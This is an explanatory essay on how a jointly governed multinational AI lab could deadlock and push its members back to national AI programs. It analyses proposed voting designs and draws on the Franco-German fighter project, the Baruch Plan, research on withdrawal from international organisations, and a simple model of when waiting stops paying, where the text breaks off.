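# Prolonged deadlock in a joint AI lab and the return to national AI programs

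## What a joint AI lab is and how it can become deadlocked

A joint AI lab is an organization in which several states jointly fund, own and govern the development of advanced AI. Researchers have proposed various designs, and on 2 December 2026 seven European states launched a research lab of this general kind.

One worry about joint AI labs is that their members will eventually disagree over a decision essential to the lab's work, such as whether to train its next model. If the voting rules let neither side win, the work would stop while developers outside the lab carried on. Membership would lose value as the deadlock continued, until a member with its own chips and researchers expected to do better alone. That member would restart its national program or put more into the one it already had. The others would see or suspect this and do the same before they fell behind. The result would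 be a race in which each developer gives up caution for speed because it expects the others to do so.

States have a reason to pool their money because frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run models and the chips that supply it. The cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year, and from 2027 only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to pay for the training, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies the file has the model. A state that quits a joint AI lab may therefore take a copy with it, which it could not do with a shared telescope.

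### Three designs

The most modest design is modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than twenty states run together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The first members would be European states and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives, and two boards of outside experts would advise on the mission and on the scaling and deployment of models.

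Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the other extreme in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. MAGIC's signatories would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though work on narrower systems could continue as before. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether states would agree to this.

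The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed of the three on voting. It appeared in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Intelsat was the organization through which the United States and its allies built the first global system of communications satellites in the 1960s. MacAskill's plan has nine founding countries. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of chips. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the AI under contract. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and is sure that many of its specifics are wrong.

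### What members may do at home

Members of an exclusive lab agree not to train the most advanced models outside it, while members of a non-exclusive lab may do so. MAGIC is exclusive by definition. A CERN-like lab of the kind Petropoulos and colleagues describe would be hard to make exclusive, because it is meant to spur a wider European AI industry.

MacAskill's project is also exclusive, but it allows exceptions. Under the draft treaty attached to the note, a member may train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in a training run) only if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. For MacAskill, exclusivity is most of the reason to have the project. Even a short monopoly gives the developer room to slow down at dangerous moments, when a pause of a few months could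 be hugely valuable. By the same logic, if one member leaves, the others lose their monopoly, which matters much more than the lost share of the budget.

The distinction also affects how a member leaves. A member of an exclusive lab has to restart work that it promised to stop. It must find staff and get data centres running, and its first large training run breaks a treaty. A member of a non-exclusive lab never stopped its national program, so it only has to speed that program up. It can move its best people and its next budget home while keeping its seat and still attending meetings.

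Defection here means restarting or speeding up a national AI program in place of the joint one, openly or secretly, with or without formal withdrawal. The definition covers states that don't formally withdraw because a state that recalls its researchers and triples its own spending has left as far as its partners are concerned. Defection can be hard to identify, however, because "in place of" describes an intention, and a state's partners may not be able to tell whether it is replacing the joint program or only insuring itself against the lab's failure.

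### Who can block a decision

Most disagreements in an organization are settled by a vote. A joint AI lab is deadlocked when it needs a decision but no option can win enough votes, so the work that depends on the decision stops or drifts. Which of these happens depends on the default, meaning what the rules prescribe when no decision is made. A finished model that needs approval before release stays in the lab. A budget that members can't agree to change may carry over from the previous year, leaving them all paying for a lab that can't afford its next training run. The risk of deadlock depends heavily on the lab's blocking minority, the smallest group of members whose refusal stops a decision.

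In MacAskill's plan, votes follow equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Other countries and companies can buy a further 23% in stages, but the companies get no votes. The last 10% goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree to stop training their own frontier models. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

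The United States can block any major decision by itself, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes and a decision needs two thirds. Any four founders can also block one, because their refusal leaves only five. Those four can be very small shareholders. If the eight junior founders held equal stakes, four of them would together own 7.5% of the project.

The draft treaty, however, requires only two thirds of the vote share for a major decision and drops the founders' separate consent. The United States keeps its veto under this version. The four small founders lose theirs, because a group that excludes the United States now needs more than a third of all votes to block a decision, and the eight other founders together have 15%. To pass a decision, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders can supply them only if practically all agree. If one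 founder of average size dissents, the United States also needs votes from the later members.

Even this assumes that the count includes all the equity. If shares without voting rights were excluded, and companies had bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just enough to pass major decisions alone. Which version applies determines whether a country such as the Netherlands shares in a veto or has almost no power. MacAskill's stated aim of meaningfully limiting American power in the most important decisions fits the summary much better than the treaty text.

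The original Intelsat had a rule for breaking some deadlocks, which the AI plan lacks. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could block these decisions by voting together. But for some of them, including the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the votes of the three non-European allies were enough. Members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they had little to disagree about, or because European governments knew their veto would lapse after 60 days and preferred to bargain early.

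Simple majority voting makes deadlock rare, but the eight junior founders can lose every vote for years. That would give them a grievance and perhaps a reason to leave, even without a deadlock. Under the six-of-nine rule, the frustrated party may well be the United States, the member best able to carry on alone. MacAskill evidently has that case in mind, since the plan includes kill switches and split model weights to guard against an American takeover of the project.

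### The decisions most likely to stick

A joint lab could most obviously become deadlocked over its next large training run. MacAskill wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If one member fears the resulting model and another fears falling behind, they have little room to compromise, because a half-sized run might satisfy neither. The risk is low in MacAskill's plan because neither training runs nor the budget are among the major decisions, so the American majority would settle both. In a lab that worked by consensus, any one member could hold them up.

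Intelsat for AGI is more vulnerable to deadlock over release, because deploying a model and publishing its weights are both major decisions. Nobody can take back published weights, so opponents of publication have good reason to hold out. Deployment is easier to reverse, but it determines who earns money from the model and whose companies and armed forces get to use it.

Disagreement over safety thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a lab must stop or add safeguards, can hold up the rest of the lab's work. The draft treaty leaves the thresholds to a "responsible scaling policy" that a supermajority has yet to agree on. Until it does, nobody can say whether a new model has passed, so a dispute over a test score also becomes one over the next training run and release.

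The founders could also disagree about where to put the data centres. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and the other half on the territory of one or more of the eight other founders. Hosting a data centre brings a country investment and physical control over machines that the others have paid for.

The project's funding is hard to settle permanently. The founders invest in proportion to their equity, and the project sells more equity in stages to finance successive training runs. Each larger run therefore reopens the question of who pays and, because votes depend on equity, can also reopen the question of who decides.

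The draft treaty also makes enforcing the project's agreements a major decision. Under the six-of-nine rule, four founders that sympathized with a departing member, or meant to follow it, could prevent the rest from punishing it. The list of major decisions does not include permitting a member to train a large model outside the project. If that omission is deliberate, the United States could use its 52% to give itself permission while the other members remained restricted.

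### The European Future AI Initiative

Governments have so far tried something much smaller. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) describes a non-profit lab committed to open science, for research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs too much compute for universities. It is due to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German IT company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running day and night.

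The sum is roughly a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need in its first three years. With that budget, EFAI may produce new ideas but is unlikely to match the largest training runs of American companies.

EFAI has also been slow to launch. It appears to be the project that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025 as the European Frontier AI Initiative. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the launch was due in late March 2026, but it came about eight months later. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The delay does not prove that the project was deadlocked, and the group grew from two states to seven in the meantime. However, *IA*, in the Luxembourg magazine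 Paperjam, notes that each state's exact commitment remains open, so the hard bargaining may still lie ahead.

Very little is known about how voting in EFAI will work. Its planned legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body for projects that several EU countries run together. According to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, at least three member states must apply for one, and the founders write its governance into the statutes. The statutes will contain the voting rules and presumably the terms for withdrawal. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) mentions an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, but an advisory role does not show how votes will be taken.

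The seven could vote as equals, vote in proportion to what they pay, or require unanimity, which would let any one of them block a decision. While the initiative was still in preparation, the Centre for Future Generations advised against consensus-based governance and cited earlier European ventures as warnings.

EFAI's founders remain free to fund other labs. They present EFAI as an addition to the European companies and startups they intend to keep supporting, and Germany, one of the founders, is already paying for other labs. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) describes Next Frontier AI, a programme run by the German federal innovation agency SPRIND that aims to create three frontier labs in Europe. If the German government lost patience with EFAI, it could immediately send its money there without breaking a promise.

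No exclusive joint frontier lab exists, so there are no cases of withdrawal or deadlock to study. The argument that deadlock leads to a race therefore rests on theory and on what happened when states fell out over other expensive technologies, such as the Franco-German fighter aircraft.

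## What earlier joint projects show about deadlock and departure

The Franco-German fighter was part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a €100 billion program that France and Germany shared with Spain. The companies designing the aircraft argued for more than a year over who should be in charge, and in June 2026 the two governments gave up on the fighter. France has continued with its own. People fear a very similar sequence in a joint AI lab.

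The order of events doesn't establish the cause, though. The deadlock may have pushed the partners apart, or both the deadlock and the split may have come from an older cause, such as a difference in what the two states wanted to build. One partner may even have already decided to leave and so stopped looking for a compromise. The cause matters to the designers of a joint AI lab because it affects whether a rule for breaking ties would help. Such a rule could save the lab if deadlock itself drives members out, but if the members want incompatible things, it may only determine which of them leaves.

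### How the fighter project stalled

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. Shortly before the project ended, Christoph Bergs and Linus Terhorst of the London defence think tank RUSI wrote in their commentary *FCAS* (2026) that its origins were mainly political. Defence budgets were tight, relations between Paris and Berlin seemed to need a reset, and pairing a fighter with a joint tank offered something to both countries' industries.

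The program had seven parts, or "pillars", including a fighter, an engine, drones, sensors and a secure network called the combat cloud. France's Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale fighter, was supposed to lead the work on the new aircraft. But France, Germany and Spain had agreed to divide the work equally, so Airbus, which represented both Germany and Spain, had two thirds of it. According to *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, the fighter could advance only if Dassault, Airbus Germany and Airbus Spain all agreed, so any one of them could block it.

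The project first got stuck in 2022, when it was due to move from a concept study to technology development. The companies had to divide among three countries what they had planned to divide between two, and they disagreed about access to one another's existing know-how. The French and German governments forced a compromise. Archambault judges that the compromise delayed the break at best and may have hastened it, because the project went ahead with the underlying dispute unresolved.

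Phase 2, in which the companies were to build demonstrators, should have begun in 2025, but neither Dassault nor Airbus submitted the necessary bid. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, wanted what he called a "best athlete" model, under which Dassault would choose the subcontractors and run the whole fighter pillar. Dassault denies reports from spring 2025 that it asked for 80% of the work. Germany's aerospace association, the Airbus works council and the union IG Metall responded by demanding protection for German industry.

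Steering boards of officials and ministers then met in the summer and autumn of 2025 but found no solution, so the dispute went to Macron and the new German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. According to RUSI, a joint statement due by Christmas never appeared, the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 brought no conclusion, and another attempt failed in mid-April. In early June, Macron and Merz talked on the sidelines of a summit in Montenegro and concluded that they had no prospect of ending the deadlock. Two German officials made this public on 8 June, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026).

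Accounts differ even on which side left. German officials described a joint decision. An official at the Élysée told the news agency AFP that the German authorities had thought it impossible to put more pressure on the companies, and the French press soon wrote of a German withdrawal. A government that leaves a joint project has good reason to call the departure mutual, and its partner has reason to dispute that.

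The spending figures also differ. Catherine Vautrin, the French defence minister, spoke in parliament of eight years and €2.5 billion of investment, according to the AFP report in Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* (2026). Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) gives €4 billion. Neither offers a breakdown. The partners signed a technology development contract in December 2022 that was worth €3.2 billion by itself, so Vautrin's figure can't include everything they had committed. It may cover only French money, or only what they had paid out by June, whereas €4 billion looks more like the total value of the contracts. On either figure, the partners had used no more than 4% of the expected €100 billion when they separated, before the expensive part of the project began.

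### What France and Germany did next

France went back to a national program almost at once. Two days after the announcement, Vautrin told parliament that nearly all of the investment would remain useful for a fighter that France would keep working on through 2040. At the end of June the French Senate adopted a €36 billion increase in the defence budget for 2026–2030, though this was for defence as a whole (Public Sénat, *Avion de combat du futur*, 2026). By September the government was also speeding up the F5, the next version of the Rafale (Newdick, *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*, 2026). The F5 and its accompanying drones are supposed to serve well into the 2030s, which gives France some time to develop a successor.

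The plan for that successor followed in October. *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) reported that in 2027 France will start the phase leading to a flying prototype, and in 2029 it will start developing the production aircraft, possibly with Sweden and India as partners. The 2027 budget has €2.74 billion for the prototype phase, according to Großwald's *France Moves the SCAF Fighter to a New Format* (2026) (SCAF is the French name for FCAS). That is more than the total Vautrin gave for the previous eight years. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since French budgets distinguish between what the state may commit in a year and what it will pay. Even so, France is clearly putting more into its own program after the joint one failed.

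Germany has moved more slowly. In the week of the collapse, Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and six German companies formed an alliance called Team Gen 6. Airbus's defence chief, Michael Schöllhorn, said they had the expertise and determination to build a sixth-generation fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* (2026). But industry sources said the move did not amount to launching a new fighter, according to Hepher and Heine's *Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project* (2026). A group of Spanish firms is working alongside the alliance, according to Singsit's *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (2026), but the alliance still has no government order.

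The eight companies wanted Berlin to decide before the end of 2026, according to Aviation Week's *German ‘Team Gen 6’ Urges Future Fighter Decision This Year*. They will probably have to wait, because in November the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he expected a decision in principle by the end of March 2027, almost ten months after the collapse. In an interview summarized in the news report *Pistorius* (2026), he said German industry could not manage such a project alone, and he named two options.

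One option is for Germany to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for 2035. The other is for Airbus to develop an aircraft with other European partners by the early 2040s. *Γερμανική απόφαση έως τον Μάρτιο για το μαχητικό έκτης γενιάς* (Karaiosifidis, 2026) cites a Handelsblatt report that Merz is more favourable to GCAP than Pistorius or the German defence industry are.

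In October, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz a place in GCAP (*Burnham offers Merz cooperation on fighter jet development*, 2026). Entry may be less attractive than it sounds, because the Italian defence minister has reportedly suggested that Germany should be only an observer, like Canada. When Merz met Giorgia Meloni in Rome on 30 November, they agreed only that their defence ministers should talk soon, with industry representatives present. Germany is also exploring a fighter with Sweden, according to *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026), but it had not chosen an option by early December.

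Of the two main partners, only France returned to a national program. Germany is looking for another group to join, largely because it has not developed a fighter and its engine by itself since 1945. The two countries show no sign of racing each other, since they are allies, neither fears the other's aircraft, and the dates they discuss are in the 2030s and 2040s. An AI lab whose members distrusted one another, in a field that changes from month to month, would not have these restraints on racing.

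### Whether the two states ever wanted the same aircraft

Many people in both capitals have a simpler explanation for the end of FCAS. They think France and Germany needed different aircraft, and that the deadlock over who would lead was a dispute about whose needs the aircraft would meet. France needs a fighter that can land on an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons. Germany needs neither, and in January 2026 Merz called the difference a fundamental incompatibility. Germany is also buying American F-35s, which will take over some tasks that France expects its new fighter to perform. In September 2025, eight years after the project's launch, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners still had no agreement on the size of the aircraft.

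This has some historical support. In 1985 France left the European project that became the Eurofighter, after similar arguments over who would lead and whether to build a version for aircraft carriers, and built the Rafale instead.

However, according to French experts whom Archambault cites, everyone knew of the French requirements in 2017, and they concerned equipment that France would add on its own to a shared aircraft. Germany then went through two phases of the project knowing about them. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) reports that Dassault first complained about its lack of control, and that the differences over requirements emerged during the quarrel that followed.

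Germany's behavior since June also fits poorly with a break over specifications, because it is considering very different aircraft. It might join GCAP, which Schöllhorn thinks would give it "more of a bomber" (translated from the headline of *Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber*, 2026), or build a fighter with Sweden, which has traditionally preferred compact aircraft. German industry is far less flexible about its own role. Airbus does not want to be a junior partner in GCAP, according to *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026), and RUSI expected German companies to accept nothing less than an equal share and real influence over the design.

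That suggests a different underlying cause. Both countries wanted to keep the ability to build fighters at home, but only one company could lead. Such a conflict can continue even after the countries agree on the aircraft's wingspan or weight.

A compromise also became less valuable to Germany while the companies argued. Germany had once been willing to make concessions on the fighter to secure the joint tank, because its makers of armored vehicles needed the work. Those companies are now growing faster than they have in decades, RUSI notes, and Merz has a much larger defence budget than earlier chancellors. In France, Macron had become too weak politically to push Dassault very hard. The same disagreement that the governments got past in 2022 might therefore have ended the project in 2026.

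### What the deadlock added

The other pillars of FCAS involved the same three states in the same years, so comparing the pillars can at least roughly separate the effect of the decision rules from the effect of the states' interests. France's Safran and Germany's MTU Aero formed a joint venture for the engine, with MTU responsible for the front and Safran for the rear. They assigned design, demonstrator and maintenance work in advance and made good progress, although Spain's late arrival caused friction there as well. The companies working on sensors and the combat cloud also divided up the tasks and argued less.

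This suggests that French and German companies could work together without deadlock, and Archambault concludes that FCAS was not doomed. The comparison with the fighter isn't entirely fair, though, because engine makers are used to joint ventures and an engine is easier to divide at the middle than the design of an airframe. Safran and MTU also had no reason to fear that the other would take over the whole business.

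The deadlock clearly did damage by stopping work the partners agreed on. All the pillars had to move from one phase to the next together, so that the parts would fit. When the fighter failed to reach phase 2, the engine, the sensors and the combat cloud could not get their next contracts either, and their existing ones began to run out. By June 2026 most of the joint work had stopped. Officials say that parts of it will survive, and Aviation Week reported that the drones and the combat cloud would enter the next development phase. Archambault calls talk of continuing parts of the joint system illusory and has the better argument, because engineers can't finish an engine for an aircraft whose size and shape nobody has settled.

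The stoppage also gave the partners less reason to stay. Leaving an active project means losing what it would have produced over the next year, but by the spring of 2026 France and Germany had almost no such output to lose. Meanwhile, each month of delay was more serious for France because its air force needed a working aircraft by 2040, on which its nuclear deterrent depends.

Finally, the delay gave both sides time to prepare. In November 2025, seven months before the project ended, Germany revealed the Combat Fighter System Nucleus, through which its companies could coordinate work for a future without FCAS, though details are sparse. Trappier had already said he was willing to build a "national FCAS". It is hard to tell, but such preparations were probably both a response to the deadlock and one of the reasons it lasted. Once each side had an alternative, neither company had much reason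 to make further concessions.

The most plausible reading of FCAS is that a conflict over industrial leadership caused the deadlock, which in turn led to a departure. With a different structure, the partners might have lived with their differences for longer, as they did on the engine, though it is unclear whether they could have done so until 2040.

### The Baruch Plan

In the early nuclear age, national weapons programs began before talks on international control deadlocked. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked.

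Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first. The commission backed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The delegates kept talking until May 1948, when the commission reported an impasse.

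The Soviet Union began working on an atomic bomb before the talks and continued throughout them. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had been running a Soviet nuclear laboratory since 1943. Stalin turned its work into a crash program on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch's speech. Kurchatov started up the first Soviet reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission's vote, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Americans also continued their weapons program during the talks, exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, only weeks after they had offered to give up their arsenal.

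The deadlock therefore can't have caused the Soviet program. If the two were linked, it was mostly because the program contributed to the deadlock. A government that expected to have its own bomb within a few years had little reason to admit foreign inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. The long negotiations also did little to delay the Soviet bomb, since Kurchatov's work continued throughout.

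Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examined this period for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people face an extremely dangerous technology, but that some of this support is tenuous or cynical. They also expect secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful part. These findings suggest that observers could misread a deadlock in a joint AI lab. A member might join, pay its share and attend every meeting while its engineers worked on a model at home. When the lab got stuck, the member could announce its national program and blame the deadlock. Its partners would then date the defection from the announcement, although it may have begun years earlier.

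The Baruch Plan is limited as a parallel for departure because the authority it proposed was never created, so the Soviet Union had nothing to leave. The plan is better evidence about the founding of an exclusive lab such as MAGIC. A state that is behind in AI would have to stop its own work when the leader already had the knowledge it lacked. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer, and a state that accepted one might do so without intending to honor it.

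### How often members leave

Two famous cases are too few to show how often deadlock ends in departure. Political scientists have assembled much larger sets of cases, although none is specifically about joint technology projects.

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organizations since 1945 and found about 200 cases in which a state withdrew. They tested explanations from domestic politics, the features of the organizations and relations between states. Withdrawal was most closely linked to diverging preferences between states, earlier withdrawals by others and the state's importance within the organization. Nationalism, the popular explanation after Brexit, was not the main driver.

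About 200 withdrawals in more than seven decades is very few. Even if the average organization had only ten members and lasted only twenty years, the 493 organizations would have had almost 100,000 years of membership, or about 500 years of membership for each withdrawal. The true withdrawal rate is probably lower, since many organizations are larger and older.

The emphasis on preferences favors the view that departure has deeper causes than a stalled vote. It doesn't refute the argument about deadlock, because states with diverging preferences are also the most likely to block each other's proposals. A study that measured only the divergence would attribute to it any harm that the resulting deadlock caused.

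In a later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states often use withdrawal, or the threat of it, to negotiate changes in an organization. Some departures are therefore attempts to end a deadlock on better terms. A member of an AI lab that announces a large national training run may be leaving, or it may be hoping that the others will give in before the run starts, and its partners have to respond before they know which.

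Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covers 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2015, more than a third of which had died. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she found that external shocks were a leading immediate cause of death, and that small, recently founded organizations and those without central structures were more likely to succumb. A joint AI lab would be new and, on most proposals, small. It could have a strong central structure, but these figures give no reason to think that an international treaty makes an organization permanent.

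Her findings also suggest that internal deadlock is less likely to end an organization than the FCAS story implies, though the term "immediate cause" calls for some caution. A shock may end an organization that had been unable to adapt because its members could not agree. The records would then list the shock as the cause, even though the deadlock had done the damage.

Many stalled organizations keep operating. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray sorted international economic organizations by whether they were still working towards their goals. About 52% were, and nearly 10% were essentially dead. The remaining 38% were "zombies", which continued to operate but made little progress towards their mandates. Gray links an organization's vitality to the quality of its staff and their freedom to act on policy.

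For a joint AI lab, this is a serious alternative to a race. Members could leave the lab open, send a few researchers and stop expecting anything from it. FCAS seemed headed for a mild form of this in June, when officials discussed keeping the name for whatever remained without the fighter. But zombie organizations survive partly because they cost little. A trade organization with a small secretariat can drift for decades without attracting the attention of finance ministers. Members of a joint lab must decide each time whether to pay several billion euros for the next training run, so the lab can't drift in the same way. EFAI has a far smaller budget and is much closer to an institution that could.

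The collections are also limited as evidence about AI because they cover only formal organizations, and *Hello, Goodbye* counts only formal withdrawals. A state that defected without resigning would still count as a member. FCAS would probably not appear, since it was a set of agreements and contracts with no organization to resign from.

### The problem with famous failures

People who argue that deadlock destroys joint projects tend to cite examples such as FCAS, which they know about because it collapsed. This is a selection problem, because the way they find cases determines what those cases have in common.

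Studying only the joint projects that lost an important member can make deadlock look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that states start 100 joint projects and that 50 of them go through a long deadlock. Five of the deadlocked projects lose an important member, as do two of the other 50. A historian who studies only those seven projects finds a deadlock in five of them, or 71%, and may well conclude that deadlocks are usually fatal. Yet 45 of the 50 deadlocked projects, or 90%, kept their important members. The full set of projects supports only the far weaker claim that departures are more common in projects with a deadlock than in those without one, at 10% against 4%.

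Deadlock might still not have caused the gap between 4% and 10%. If the 50 deadlocked projects also had members with more divergent aims, some of the extra departures would have happened under any voting rule. Testing this requires comparing projects whose members disagreed equally but whose rules differed. The contrast between the FCAS engine and the FCAS fighter is therefore more useful here than another example of a collapsed project.

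Memory makes the selection worse, because people call a long dispute a deadlock only if it ends in a rupture and remember it as a negotiation if it ends in an agreement. The partners in the ITER fusion reactor spent about a year and a half unable to agree on where to build it, and they are still building it together. FCAS got past a blockage in 2022. If the companies had submitted their bids in 2025, hardly anyone outside the defence industry would remember the 2022 blockage.

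## How long a member will wait before it leaves

The partners in FCAS missed deadlines for more than a year before they gave up on the fighter. A government may have good reason to let a dispute drag on even when every month of it is expensive, though the delay can look like indecision from outside. It may be right to stay in January and to leave in August, even if nothing has visibly changed in between.

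### Why members let a dispute drag on

Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. Two sides want the same prize, each decides how long to hold out for it, and waiting harms both. The first to give in loses the prize. Suppose two members of a joint AI lab want to train the next model, but each wants the data centre on its own territory. Although both would prefer either site to no model, each has a reason to wait another month because the other may give in first.

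The political scientist James Fearon applied this idea to treaties in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. They then have to keep to the deal, although each could gain for a while by cheating. Earlier theorists had concentrated on the cheating, and they argued that states cooperate more easily when they care a lot about the future, because a cheater then has more to lose from retaliation.

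Fearon accepted this but showed that caring about the future also makes it harder to reach a deal. A state that wins better terms enjoys them for as long as the agreement lasts. The longer it lasts, the more those terms are worth and the longer it makes sense to hold out for them.

In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses five times as much per year by having no agreement as it would by accepting the worse deal instead of the better one. The states discount future benefits by about 10% a year. Even in the model's slowest equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. If the discount rate is 5%, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of two years, and the chance of agreeing within a year falls to 39%.

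This suggests that the longest disputes in a joint AI lab would be over voting shares and the sites of data centres. These matter for as long as the lab exists, so members should fight much harder over them than over the release of one model. A release decision matters for perhaps a year, until a better model replaces it, so members have little reason to spend half of that year arguing. Fearon expects quick agreement in such cases, and gives the example of central banks that briefly work together to steady a currency. The distinction is less clear in practice, since members may treat the first release as a precedent for all the later ones.

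Waiting can also reveal how much a deadlock harms a state. In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the deadlock harms the other, and the state that is harmed less holds out longer. Any government can say that it would manage without the next training run, but going without one for six months is much more convincing, because a government that badly needed the run would probably have given in by then.

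The model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually offer something in between. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer about whether the states would then agree at once or still delay for a long time. MacAskill's plan contains one such compromise, with half of the compute in the United States and half elsewhere. A compromise is harder to find on whether to publish an AI model's weights. Delay can also have more ordinary causes, such as the complexity of the subject or the time a government needs to win support at home.

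The model explains why members wait, but not why one would wait for six months and then leave. Its states can only hold out or give in. Fearon mentions that a side may break off the talks and look for other partners, but he treats this as one of the costs of delay and doesn't model it as a choice. In the version where both sides know each other's costs, the chance that the other side gives in stays the same from month to month, so waiting is as promising after a year as on the first day. A member will change its mind only if it learns something from the wait itself.

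### When waiting stops paying

A simple rule can represent the member's choice. Let *S* be the value of a share in a working lab and *L* the value of leaving now, after all exit costs. Let *h* be the chance that the deadlock ends in the coming month, and *c* the cost of waiting for that month. A member that leaves today gets *L*. One that waits a month pays *c* and gets *S* if the deadlock ends. If it doesn't end, the member can still leave and get *L*. As long as *L* stays constant, waiting another month is therefore worth

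*hS* + (1 − *h*)*L* − *c*,

which is more than *L* whenever

*h*(*S* − *L*) > *c*.

The member should wait another month as long as the chance of a settlement in that month, multiplied by the value a settlement would add, exceeds what the member loses by waiting.

If *S* = 100, *L* = 40 and *c* = 2, a settlement would add 60, so waiting is worthwhile while *h* is above 2/60, or about 3.3%. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real lab.

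But the member doesn't know *h*, because it doesn't know what kind of dispute it is in. Suppose one kind has a 10% chance of settling each month and the other never settles. The second kind might arise because the members want incompatible things, as many people believe France and Germany did. Fearon gives another reason, which is that states have no incentive to bargain seriously, and may as well hold out forever, if they expect nobody to honor any of the possible deals.

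At first the member thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so it estimates *h* at half of 10%, or 5%. It stays because waiting another month brings an expected gain of 3 and a loss of 2.

A month passes without a settlement. This was certain if the dispute is hopeless, but had only a 90% chance if the dispute can be settled. The odds that it can be settled therefore fall from 1:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of 47.4%, and *h* falls to 4.7%. Each further month without a settlement multiplies the odds by 0.9 again.

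| Silent months so far | Chance that the dispute can be settled | Chance of a settlement next month (*h*) | Expected gain from waiting another month | Cost of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 44.8% | 4.5% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 4.2% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 39.6% | 4.0% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 37.1% | 3.7% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 34.7% | 3.5% | 2.1 | 2 |
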